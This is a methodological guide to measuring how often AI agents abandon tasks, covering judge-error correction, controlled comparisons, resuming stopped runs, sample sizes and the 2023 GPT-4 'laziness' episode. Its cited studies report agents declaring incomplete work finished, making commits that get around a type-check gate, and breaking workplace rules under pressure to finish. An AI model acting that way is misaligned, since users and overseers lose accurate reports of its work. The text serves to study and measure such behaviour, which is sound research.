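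Timing can matter too, since an agent that notices a contradiction only after cancelling the user's flight has stopped too late. Liu and colleagues describe concurrent work by Luo and colleagues, who made tasks from existing benchmarks impossible and measured both whether agents stopped and how quickly they did so.

To test for abandonment, the tester can add a second version of each task in which stopping is right, such as a copy of the project where the last 30 files are write-protected. A better prompt would lower the stopping rate in the version that can be finished and leave it high in the other. If a new prompt lowers the rate equally in both, it has only made the model less likely to stop, whether or not stopping is right.

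### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge that labels runs will flag some wrongly and miss some real cases of abandonment. If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity (the share of abandoned runs it flags) and specificity (the share of other runs it doesn't flag), simple algebra gives a better estimate of the true abandonment rate.

Let p be the true rate of abandonment, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge flags a share Se × p of all runs correctly. It also flags a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) by mistake. The total share flagged, q, is therefore

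q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with p gives

q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1)

and so

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 8% of runs. The estimated true rate of abandonment is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. In 1,000 runs, about 35 would be abandoned, and the judge would flag about 32 of them, along with about 48 of the other 965. The judge is right about 95% of the time, but its rate is more than twice the true one because most runs are not abandoned and it wrongly flags 5% of those.

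The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the tester measured specificity on 100 runs known to be fine and the judge flagged five, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. At 2%, the corrected rate of abandonment would be 6.8%. At 11%, false alarms alone would account for more than the 8% of runs the judge flagged, and the formula would give a negative number, so the data are consistent with no abandonment at all. When abandonment is rare, it is therefore worth spending most of the checking effort on runs that were fine.

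Published figures for a judge may be too rough for this purpose. Cemri and colleagues tested o1 as a judge and reported an accuracy of 0.94, a recall (sensitivity) of 0.77 and a precision (the share of its flags that were right) of 0.833. These figures imply a specificity of about 0.97. If that judge flagged 8% of runs, the true rate would be 6.8%, nearly double the estimate for the judge above. But the test used only five transcripts, the annotators' third set, and ten correct flags, three misses and two false alarms would be enough to produce the same recall and precision. The figures also combine all 14 kinds of failure, so the judge could be much better or worse at spotting early endings.

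Uncorrected rates can also understate the difference between two models. If the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 8% of runs for one model and 12% for another, the second model's flagged rate is 50% higher, but its corrected rate is more than twice as high (8.2% compared with 3.5%). This correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. The judge may wrongly flag a model that ends every message with a polite offer to do more more often than a terse one, so the tester should measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

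With a few hundred runs or fewer, it may be simpler to have a person read every run that the judge flags, which removes the false alarms without a formula. In the example with 1,000 runs, the person would read 80 and find about 32 real cases. Another three or four would remain among the 920 runs that the judge passed, and a spot check of 100 of the 920 would probably find none of them.

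## Designing a controlled comparison

In a controlled comparison, groups of runs differ only in the factor under test. Testers call each group an arm.

The developer with 50 type errors wants to test whether a sentence explaining that the harness compacts the conversation makes the model less likely to stop early. The developer writes a plan before the first run, which might look like this.

| Part of the design | What the developer writes down |
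|---|---|
| Claim | On this task, the sentence about compaction lowers the share of runs that this model abandons |
| One factor | One arm gets the sentence, and the other gets a sentence of the same length about an unrelated feature of the harness |
| Held fixed | Model snapshot, harness version, system prompt, effort setting, limits and project files |
| Order | Runs in pairs, one from each arm, with a coin toss to decide which goes first |
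| Outcome | "Abandoned" under the coding rule, which is now frozen |
| A task the model can finish | A version with ten errors, which the model completed in nine of ten trial runs |

### Changing one factor

The claim in the plan specifies the model, the task and the direction of the change, so some results would count against it. Almost any result would fit a vaguer claim, such as "Models get anxious about context."

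A controlled comparison should change only one factor, but testers often change several under one name. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a workplace rule, so the right course was to stop short and report back. They ran each task with and without what they call persistence, which combined instructions in the system prompt to complete the work, a similar sentence in the user's request, and up to six automatic messages that sent the agent back to work when it stopped. Persistence raised violations of rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%, but that increase is the combined effect of all three changes.

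To learn which part mattered, Lee and colleagues added an arm in which the harness sent only the label that marks a message as automatic, with no request to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, this made no significant difference to violations. In half of the 439 pairs of runs where the agent broke the rule only with persistence, it did so before any automatic message arrived, so those messages account for at most half of the added violations.

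Adding a sentence to a prompt also draws attention to the sentence's subject, which may change behaviour whatever the sentence says. *Why do models task game*, a study of models that pass off incomplete work as finished, includes a good control for this. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a program faster without changing its output, but the automatic test that checked the output was switched off. The researchers took a run in which the model submitted faulty work as ready, and restarted it many times from a point shortly before that decision. They inserted a notice that the test was back on in one arm, and a notice that it was still off in a control arm. The false submissions disappeared in the first arm and changed little in the control, so being reminded of the test can't explain the result.

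The same notice had no such effect in another run of the same task, where the model marked its work ready in 73 of 96 restarts without the notice and 55 of 57 with it. Restarting from a stored point removes a lot of random variation, but the result may hold only for that point, so a tester should use several points.

A result may also depend on the exact wording. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents industrial data to analyse, with checks along the way that determined whether the next analysis was valid. The tasks came in pairs that required the same decision, but the data called for continuing in one task and for stopping or changing course in the other. In a pre-registered replication, with the plan recorded before the runs began, two models attempted each of 32 tasks three times under each of five conditions, for 960 runs in total. The task files were identical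 to the byte.

Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in both halves of a pair at an average of 2.3 of 16 decision points. The average rose to 10.0 when the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, and a paraphrase of that permission had nearly the same effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed below five with either wording. Peng and colleagues had chosen these models because, in an earlier round, permission changed GPT-6 Astra's results the most and DeepSeek V4 Pro's the least. Picking extremes tends to exaggerate a contrast, so this one was worth checking in new runs, where it appeared again.

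### Holding the rest fixed and shuffling the runs

The harness may add text that the tester never wrote. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) compares how agents behave when the user is silent, agrees or asks questions. Its agent framework sent three messages of its own in the user's name, two of which asked the agent to keep going, and the authors suppressed all three. A tester who overlooked such messages would urge the model on in every arm, which could make abandonment too rare to study. The framework also left the system prompt out of its transcripts, so the authors had to rerun the same software to recover it.

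Conditions can change during an experiment without anyone noticing. *Why do models task game* describes a test during which other work on the machine slowed it down, and the model's speed readings jumped between about 170 and 800 milliseconds. The model treated the readings as unreliable and used this as a reason to declare success. If every run in one arm had taken place during the slowdown, its effects would have looked like effects of the condition being tested.

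Shuffling the order spreads such accidents across the arms, so with the developer's pairs, a slow hour or an unannounced update to a hosted model affects both arms about equally. Strict alternation is a little riskier than a coin toss because it can coincide with something else that alternates, such as requests that switch between two servers. Every run also needs a fresh copy of the project and no memory of earlier chats.

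When a comparison covers several tasks, pairing also keeps differences in task difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of persistence. Lee and colleagues compared each run with persistence to one without it, using the same model and the same version of the same task, so a hard task would lower performance in both arms.

### Fixing the outcome and checking the tasks

Besides freezing the coding rule, the tester has to choose one main outcome in advance, because a single run produces dozens of numbers and some will differ between the arms by luck. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a method for making agents support a claim of completion with evidence. Its one primary outcome is stopping without that support when the work is incomplete but recoverable. Agents ran each task from two stored points, one with the work complete and one with it incomplete, so stopping was right in the first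 case and premature in the second. From the incomplete point, agents stopped prematurely in none of 66 runs with the new method and in 40 of 66 with an ordinary controller.

The tester should also name a second outcome that could get worse as the first improves. Across all the tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, permission to stop raised Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course from 23% to 79%, but lowered its correct decisions to go on from 82% to 67%. A tester who measured only one of these outcomes would have reported either a large improvement or only harm.

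The comparison is useful only if the task can be done. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get medical care, for example by finding out who will pay for a walker. For every case, a program searched for a safe route to the required outcomes, and a further test followed that route using only the tools and information an agent would have. They repeated the check whenever they added a delay, a deadline or a misleading contact.

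That procedure shows that a solution exists, but a particular model may still be unable to find it, so the developer's plan includes a ten-error version that the model usually completes. If the model starts failing that version too, something in the setup has probably broken.

### Testing ability by resuming stopped runs

Forcing agents to continue can show whether they stopped when they could still have done useful work. To measure this, a tester can save the conversation and files when a run stops, then later restore both, send the single word "Continue", and resume the run with its limits reset. The coding rule then determines whether the resumed run finished the job.

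Suppose 40 runs stopped early. After the prompt "Continue", 26 finish, six try everything that remains and fail, and eight stop again. So the model could have finished at least 26 of the 40 runs (65%). The six that failed look like capability failures. The eight that stopped again are undetermined, because the model may be unable to go on or may have stopped for the same reason as before.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies one run by qwen3.7-max as giving up. The model had been assigned a research project with several stages. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis but no code, and it ended with "Ready for your next instruction." This run is a good candidate for a test in which the user replies "Continue" once. If the model then completed the project, it had been able to do the work and had merely handed it back.

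The tester has to decide beforehand how many times to send the message. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports that agents made to continue after stopping achieved more, but that the gains varied with task difficulty and shrank as the runs grew longer.

The wording of the automatic message also matters. Lee and colleagues automatically told the agent to "keep going until you have finished the requested task", and their results show that pressure to finish can lead agents to break rules. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* includes gentler options, such as "Okay, continue." and "(No user response.)". "Okay" could sound like approval of the work so far, so a bare "Continue" is probably closer to neutral. "(No user response.)" is a useful control. If as many runs finish after it as after an instruction to continue, the model needed only another turn.

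Even a bare "Continue" may lead a model to keep going when it had a good reason to stop. The tester can check for this by also resuming some runs that stopped for a good reason, such as a write-protected folder, and counting how often the model then tries to get around the protection.

False completions are harder to test this way because the model may reply that the work is done. The tester can then list the remaining errors, but this tests whether the model can finish once it is told what is missing, so the result belongs in a separate column.

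In a study by Vasudevan and colleagues, 1,053 runs did not reach all the required outcomes. Of these, 744 (71%) ended because the agent closed the case itself, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. When the researchers gave models far more help by supplying a route that worked, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2.

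These models could carry out the individual steps, but the size of the improvement suggests that finding the steps was the hard part. Many of the 744 runs that ended early may therefore have ended because the agent had run out of ideas. Resuming those runs without providing the route would help distinguish agents that had run out of ideas from agents that had an obvious next step and didn't take it.

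### Ten, 51 or 258 type errors

An experiment posted online in August 2026 is similar to the running example. It uses Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model that doesn't write out its reasoning before it acts, and a task adapted from *Why do models task game*. The model had to write a script that runs the type checker mypy before every commit (a saved set of changes) and blocks the commit if mypy finds errors. It then had to make a commit that passed this check. The code already contained type errors, and the prompt told the model to fix any that came up.

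The researchers varied the number of errors and ran the model 100 times at each level, with a limit of 100 steps per run. They determined the results from the files and commits, not from the model's final message.

| Type errors at the start | Quit without committing | Quit without a single repair edit | Median steps before quitting | Clean commits | Workaround commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
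| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 | 15 | 25 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 | 0 | 22 |

The number of runs that quit rose from 58 to 76. The 95% interval for that increase is roughly 5 to 31 percentage points, so the rise was probably real but could be small. The number of runs that quit without a single repair edit rose from 1 to 71, with an interval of roughly 61 to 79 points.

The total shows little of the change because it combines two kinds of quitting that moved in opposite directions. Quits after at least one repair edit fell from 57 to 5, while quits without an edit rose. With ten errors, the typical quitting run lasted 56 steps and ran the type checker six times, and many of those runs would probably count as capability failures under the coding rule. With 258 errors, the typical quitting run stopped after 17 steps. The number of quits without an edit is therefore a much closer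 measure of task abandonment than the total.

The write-up also gives them as shares of the runs that quit (2%, 78% and 93%). Shares of all 100 runs are safer to compare, because the number of errors also affects how many runs quit.

The researchers had expected more errors to produce more cheating, but workaround commits showed no such trend, and abandonment became the main finding. This suggests that they chose this outcome after seeing the results. A 70-point difference is far too large to come from choosing the luckiest of a few outcomes, but a repeat of the experiment should specify in advance that its outcome is quitting without an edit.

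The experiment's weakest evidence is on whether the model could have done the work. The model made a clean commit in 15 runs with ten errors and in none with 51 or 258. The researchers write that a full repair of 258 errors would not fit within 100 steps. The 100-step cap can't have ended the quitting runs, most of which stopped long before it, but because of the cap, the experiment provides little evidence about what would have happened had they continued. Resuming the 71 runs with a higher cap would be an easy way to find out.

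Another model may be able to do the task. In *Why do models task game*, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs on a version with 258 errors, and presumably fixed them in the other 31. But its prompt did not include the explicit request to fix errors, so the two results are not a controlled comparison of the models.

The researchers made each version by mixing two copies of the package, one with type annotations and one without. Besides the number of errors, the versions therefore differed in which parts of the code had errors, how much work the code needed, and presumably how much text mypy printed. The researchers interpret the quitting as a reflex triggered by the raw count, because the model never worked out how much repair the count implied. But they also estimate that the repair grows by about one line per error, so the experiment can't show whether the model responded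 to the count or the workload.

Vasudevan and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They removed the delays, deadlines and misleading contacts from their cases, which should have made the cases easier, but success fell by 7.8 points for one model and 11.3 for the other. They suggest that some of these obstacles had also given the agents useful information. In both studies, the factor's name describes only part of what changed.

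In one run with 258 errors that ended after 12 steps, the model's final message said the blocked commit was "exactly what we wanted", since it showed that the script worked. This is a false completion, because the prompt asked for the errors to be fixed. The model may have misunderstood the task, which would be a simpler explanation than a reaction to the number of errors.

### Promising partial credit

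The researchers then kept the 258 errors and added a paragraph about grading to the prompt, though they never awarded any credit. In the all-or-nothing arm, they told the model it would get credit only for a commit that passed cleanly. In the partial-credit arm, they told it that its score would be the share of type errors it had fixed, even without a commit.

The model began a mypy-verified repair in 1 of 100 runs with all-or-nothing credit and in 41 of 100 with partial credit, a difference of 40 percentage points (95% interval roughly 30 to 50). With no text about grading, it had done so in 2 of 100 runs. Each of the two grading arms had 12 workaround commits.

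This comparison is cleaner than the one between error counts because the code and task stayed the same and only the added paragraph differed. The rate was already 2% in the run without grading text, so the all-or-nothing text could hardly have lowered it. This shows that the gap comes from the promise of partial credit.

The result concerns only whether a run started the work. None of the partial-credit runs completed the repair, and 18 of them ran out of steps partway through.

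The two paragraphs also differ in more than the credit they offer. The partial-credit paragraph states that type-error fixes will be measured, while the other is mainly about landing a commit. The model may have started repairs because the text made clear that they were part of the job. A control arm could include the sentence "The number of type errors fixed will be recorded after the session" without mentioning credit. If the model began repairs just as often in that arm, the promised credit would not explain why it began them.

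One of the published examples also shows a problem with the measurement. After 43 steps, a partial-credit run had one error left out of 258 and a score of 0.996. But the remaining error was a syntax error, and mypy normally stops at a syntax error without checking the rest of the code. The model wrote that there were still type errors "throughout the codebase". The run had probably broken a file in a way that hid the other errors, rather than fixing 257 of them. The write-up doesn't say exactly what counts as a verified repair, so it would be worth checking whether any of the 41 runs qualified because a syntax error lowered the count in the same way. A better outcome measure would reject any file that mypy can't parse.

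The two experiments support two fairly narrow claims about Qwen-3-Coder-30B in this environment. It is much more likely to quit before attempting a repair when the code has many errors, and much more likely to begin one when the prompt promises partial credit. The experiments don't show that the model dislikes hard work, which is only one of the explanations that fit the results. *Why do models task game* leaves open whether models try less on tasks they are averse to, and describes findings of this kind as very specific to the model and the environment.

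### Separating the error count from the work

The next experiment should vary the number of reported errors and the amount of work independently. This is possible because one mistake can produce many error messages, and a single error may require a substantial rewrite. For example, if ten shared definitions have the wrong type, mypy may report an error in every place that uses them, but ten one-line changes will clear all the errors. A tester could build four versions of the same package, combining few or many errors with little or much work.

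| Errors reported | Lines to change | Quits without an edit if the model reacts to the count | Quits without an edit if it reacts to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | Few | Few |
| 10 | About 250 | Few | Many |
| 258 | About 10 | Many | Few |
| 258 | About 250 | Many | Many |

A model can react to the amount of work only if it has some idea of how much there is. The tester should therefore record whether the model opened any of the faulty files before it quit. If it usually quits after seeing 258 errors but reading none of the code, the real workload can't have had much influence on its decision.

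The length of mypy's output needs its own test, since 258 messages take up much more of the context window than ten. In an extra arm, the harness could print the total and only the first ten messages. If the model then starts work as often as it does with ten errors, the problem was probably the length of the output rather than the number of errors.

Before the main runs, a script should confirm that each version can be fully repaired, and trial runs should show how many steps a model needs to do it. Setting the step limit at twice that number would leave room for mistakes. The trial runs should also show that at least one of the models can finish every version, including the two with 250 lines to change.

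The experiment also needs several tasks, because Python type errors may be unusual. Broken links in a manual would work, since one wrong setting can cause hundreds of them, and so would missing entries in a translation file. The prompt for every task should be equally explicit that the model is to fix all the faults, so that a blocked commit or a working link checker doesn't look like success.

Testing several models matters at least as much. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished early in nearly half of tasks, GPT-5 in 13.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. But in 84.5% of tasks GPT-5 never declared itself finished, and it tended to stop and ask whether it should proceed. Counting only declared finishes would make GPT-5 look fairly persistent, so the coding rule also has to cover cases where a model stops to ask whether to continue.

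The tester would then send the word "Continue" in every run where the model quit without editing the code. The version with 258 errors and ten lines to change is especially useful here because the repair takes only a few steps. If the model clears all 258 errors after that prompt, it was able to do the job when it stopped.

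## Choosing the number of runs and analysing them

In late 2023 many users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had become lazy. On 8 December OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and was looking into a fix. If the model hadn't changed, one possible explanation was the date, which system prompts often contain. According to Science Times (2023), a user named Mike Swoopskee suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off big projects until the new year. This idea became known as the winter break hypothesis.

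### A 5% difference and a failed rerun

Rob Lynch tested the idea and posted his results on 11 December. He sent GPT-4 Turbo the same coding request 954 times through the API, with a system prompt that gave the month as May in 477 requests and December in the other 477. In his post, which Willison quotes in full, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test comparing the two averages gave a p-value below 0.00000023. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the month had no effect.

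The post doesn't give a unit for the lengths. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports them in characters, and Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* reports them in tokens. The unit must have been characters, because GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens in one reply.

The next day Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, posted that he still couldn't reproduce the result "at N=240". He said a t-test was invalid because the lengths were not normally distributed, and concluded that ChatGPT had no seasonal disorder. Van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that Arawjo used a test suited to such data and found no difference. Ximalaya Technology Team also describes a rerun by an unnamed user with 80 completions per month and a p-value of about 0.089, which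 is above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

The t-test requires the averages to be roughly normally distributed, not the individual lengths. Averages of 477 values usually are, unless a few values are extreme, so Arawjo's objection to the test is weaker than it sounds. Lynch could have avoided the question with a permutation test, which pools all 954 lengths, splits them at random into two groups thousands of times, and counts how often the gap between their averages reaches the observed 212 characters.

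The reruns also have to be judged by their power, which is the probability of a significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. Lynch's p-value corresponds to a gap of about 5.2 standard errors, so the standard error of his difference was about 212 / 5.2 = 41 characters. For two groups of n completions,

standard error = standard deviation × √(2/n)

which gives a standard deviation of about 630 characters. The 95% interval for Lynch's difference runs from about 132 to 292 characters. The table gives the power of a rerun with the same spread, first if the true gap is 212 characters and then if it is 132.

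| Completions per month | Standard error | Power for a gap of 212 | Power for a gap of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 56% | 26% |
| 120 | 82 | 74% | 37% |
| 240 | 58 | 96% | 63% |
| 477 | 41 | Over 99% | 90% |

The rerun with 80 completions per month therefore had little better than an even chance of detecting the effect Lynch reported. If its December answers were the shorter ones, its p-value of 0.089 implies a gap of about 170 characters, with a confidence interval from roughly −25 to 365. That interval includes both zero and the 212 characters Lynch reported, so the rerun neither confirmed nor refuted his result.

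Arawjo doesn't say in his post whether 240 was the number per month or in total. If it was per month, his result is fairly good evidence against a gap of 212 characters, but not against a smaller one. If it was the total, he would have missed a real gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

Matei Zaharia, one of the researchers who had measured changes in GPT-4 earlier that year, told CIO Dive that the small difference "could well just be due to chance". But chance in the sampling is a poor explanation for a p-value that low. Other explanations are more plausible. Lynch used only one coding task, and his post doesn't say whether he mixed the May and December requests or sent one batch after the other.

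A shorter answer may also still complete the task. For example, a program can be 5% shorter because it has fewer comments. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a better rule: an answer is lazy only if it is much shorter than requested and also misses an explicit requirement. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, for instance, both left out Bell inequalities, which the prompt explicitly required. Lynch could have run each program and counted the ones that didn't do the task.

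On 25 January 2024, in *New embedding models and API updates*, OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" in which the model doesn't complete a task. This supports the users who had complained of unfinished work, but not the winter break hypothesis, since the announcement doesn't mention any effect of the date.

### What it means when no run fails

A tester often wants to know how rare a behaviour is after looking for it and finding nothing. If a model abandons a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no abandonment in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

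(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model abandons its task in none of n runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the abandonment rate at about 3/n. With no abandonment in 100 runs, the rate is probably below 3%. With none in 20 runs, the exact bound is 14%, so 20 failed attempts to reproduce the abandonment shown in a screenshot are compatible with a behaviour that occurs in one run out of ten.

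The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

| True rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Observing one abandoned run doesn't establish how often a model abandons tasks. If one run in 300 is abandoned, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.01% to 1.8%. Such bounds also assume that the tester recognises every abandoned run. If a judge catches only 90% of them and flags none in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3.3/n instead of 3/n.

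For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs, which few people can afford. It is usually cheaper to find conditions under which the behaviour is more common, such as a nearly full context window, and test under those. The resulting rate applies to those conditions and not to ordinary use.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Comparing two rates takes more runs than most people expect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the approximate number of runs in each arm is

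n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs per arm.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 55 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

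The rate doubles in every row, but the number of runs needed rises steeply as the behaviour gets rarer. Large effects need far fewer runs, so 100 runs per arm were ample for the type-error experiment, where the rate rose from 1% to 71%.

Suppose a tester can do only 100 runs per arm and the true rates are 5% and 10%. The power is about 27%, so the test will miss the difference nearly three times out of four. To be significant, the observed gap will usually have to be at least seven or eight points, although the true gap is five. Small studies that report a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate it, and a rerun sized to detect the published effect will often be too small.

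It is better to plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision. If the developer with the type errors would add the sentence about compaction only for a ten-point reduction in abandonment, the study does not need enough runs to detect a two-point reduction. After the runs, the interval for the difference is more useful than the p-value. With 5 abandonments in 100 runs in one arm and 10 in 100 in the other, the interval is about −2 to 12 points. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be correct but would hide the possibility that the rate more than doubled.

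Lynch's test cost about $28, according to Ximalaya Technology Team, or roughly three cents per completion. An hour-long agent run costs much more, so testers of agents have to choose their comparisons more carefully.

### Many runs on few tasks

These formulas assume that runs are independent. Runs of the same task usually aren't, because some tasks make a model quit much more often than others. Suppose a tester runs each of 20 tasks 20 times, and the model abandons three of the tasks half the time and the other 17 about 3% of the time. The overall rate is 10%, but most cases come from those three tasks, and a different choice of tasks could easily have given 5% or 20%.

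The intra-task correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is 0 if every task has the same abandonment rate, and 1 if each task always ends the same way. In this example it is about 0.3. With m runs per task, the total number of runs has to be divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 runs per task and a within-task correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 400 runs give about as much information about the overall rate as 60 independent runs. The 95% interval for the 10% rate is about 2% to 18% after allowing for the correlation, compared with about 7% to 13% if the tester treats all 400 runs as independent.

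| Tasks | Runs per task | Equivalent independent runs if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | 4 | 211 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 |

Adding runs to the same 20 tasks would barely help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent runs. The tester needs more tasks instead. Repeated runs are still useful for learning about one particular task, and the tester needs some to measure ρ.

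A comparison suffers less if both arms use the same tasks, because a task that makes the model quit often will do so in both. The remaining problem is that the effect itself may vary between tasks. Suppose that a new prompt lowers abandonment from 20% to 10% on average, that this drop varies between tasks with a standard deviation of ten points, and that ρ is 0.3 in each arm. With 40 tasks and five runs per task in each arm, the variance of one task's observed difference is

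0.7 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 5 + 0.01 = 0.045

The first term is the chance variation between individual runs, and the 0.01 is the variation in the effect between tasks. The standard error of the average over 40 tasks is √(0.045 / 40), or 3.4 percentage points, and the power is about 83%. If the tester uses the same 400 runs on ten tasks, with 20 runs per task in each arm, the power falls to about 54%.

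In a simple analysis, the tester calculates one number per task, the difference between the arms, and treats those numbers as the data. If the new prompt does better on 15 of 20 tasks and worse on the other five, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

Results from runs on the same day can be correlated, just as results from runs of the same task can. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same prompts every day. The model usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days in September it gave the end of August. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on those days, compared with 71.0 on the days when it gave January. On one day in the middle of the period, it gave January again and its comments returned to their usual length.

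The users had changed nothing, so something about the service had probably changed. Someone who ran one arm on 18–21 September and the other a week later could have found a 16% difference in length and attributed it to the wrong factor. Comments were also longer on a few other days for no obvious reason. Even thousands of comments collected over two days therefore sample the conditions on only those days. This is another reason to mix the arms within each day and spread the runs over several days.

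### The fixed-effect fallacy

Running the same prompt more times doesn't show how a model behaves on other prompts. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that sent one physics problem to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months, for 6,930 answers in total. This is a good design for finding out whether performance on that problem varies with the time of day, but it can't show whether performance on other problems varies in the same way.

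Psychologists have had this problem too. Experimenters would test many people on a short list of words and then draw conclusions about the whole language, although a different list might have given a different result. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treated the chosen words as fixed rather than as a sample of the language.

Ball, Chen and Herley, in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), found the same problem in claims about GPT-4. They gave it simple tasks with definite answers, such as counting items in a list or multiplying two numbers, and ran enough trials to separate real differences from luck. Seemingly trivial changes to the wording or inputs shifted accuracy by far more than sampling could explain. In the counting task, accuracy depended on what the items were and on whether the item to be counted made up about 50% or 70% of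 the list. Ball and colleagues conclude that intuitions from dealing with people are a very unreliable guide to which changes should not matter.

A tester can't assume that an abandonment rate for one phrasing of a request holds for a paraphrase, or that a rate for Python type errors holds for broken links. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies sampling theory and experimental design to model evaluations so that researchers can state how precise their results are. The tester also has to state which population an error bar covers. If the claim is about one task, the tester can calculate the error bar from repeated runs of that task. If it is about coding tasks in general, the tester has to draw tasks from a wide range of coding work and calculate the error bar from how much the results vary between tasks. Ten tasks that one person thought up are a weak basis for a claim about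 coding tasks in general, even when the formula gives a narrow interval.

The winter break test had this problem in two ways, because it used one task and one system prompt per month. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models questions from four benchmarks, changing only the date in the system prompt. They used nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The models always picked the most probable next token, and a rerun with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the change of date.

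Between two dates, the answers to a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong. Most of these switches cancelled out, so accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. The answers to a given question also differed in length, by an average absolute difference of 5% for the most consistent model and 27% for the least consistent.

Two arbitrary dates might therefore produce a difference of about 5% on one task, even if December has no special effect. This comparison is rough because Lynch averaged over hundreds of random completions, and averages should vary less than single answers. GPT-4 Turbo was also not among the models tested. A proper test would compare perhaps ten dates in May with ten in December on 50 different tasks, to see whether the December dates as a group gave more unfinished work.

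Dates matter to other tests too. Zahran and colleagues checked 11 widely used evaluation programs and found that none fixed the date by default. A tester who runs one arm on Monday and the other on Tuesday may unknowingly send a different prompt in each, so the date should also be held fixed.

### Testing many things and stopping early

At the 5% level, about one test in 20 will be significant by chance when there is no real effect. If a tester measures 20 independent outcomes, such as refusals, hand-backs, steps and tool calls, the chance that at least one will be significant by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Comparing each of 12 months with every other takes 66 tests, of which about three would be significant by luck.

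The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. Lynch's result would pass easily even if he had tried all 66 pairs of months and reported only the best, so picking the best pair can't explain it. The correction reduces power, though, and a tester who has named one main outcome in advance doesn't need it for that outcome.

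Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that did the most damage. Reporting the worst date's score on the same questions used to choose it would have exaggerated the harm, so they searched on 32 questions, chose the date on another 32, and measured its effect on 96 new ones. They also corrected for testing 24 combinations of model and benchmark. gpt-oss-20B lost 15.6 points on a test of following instructions, mostly because more of its answers ran on without finishing. This drop was significant before the correction but not after it. The effect may still be real, since 96 questions are too few to rule it out, and it would be worth testing on a larger set.

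With stored logs, a tester can explore half of the tasks freely, choose one hypothesis, and test it on the other half. The split has to be by task, because if runs of the same task are in both halves, a hypothesis based on a quirk of that task will seem to be confirmed.

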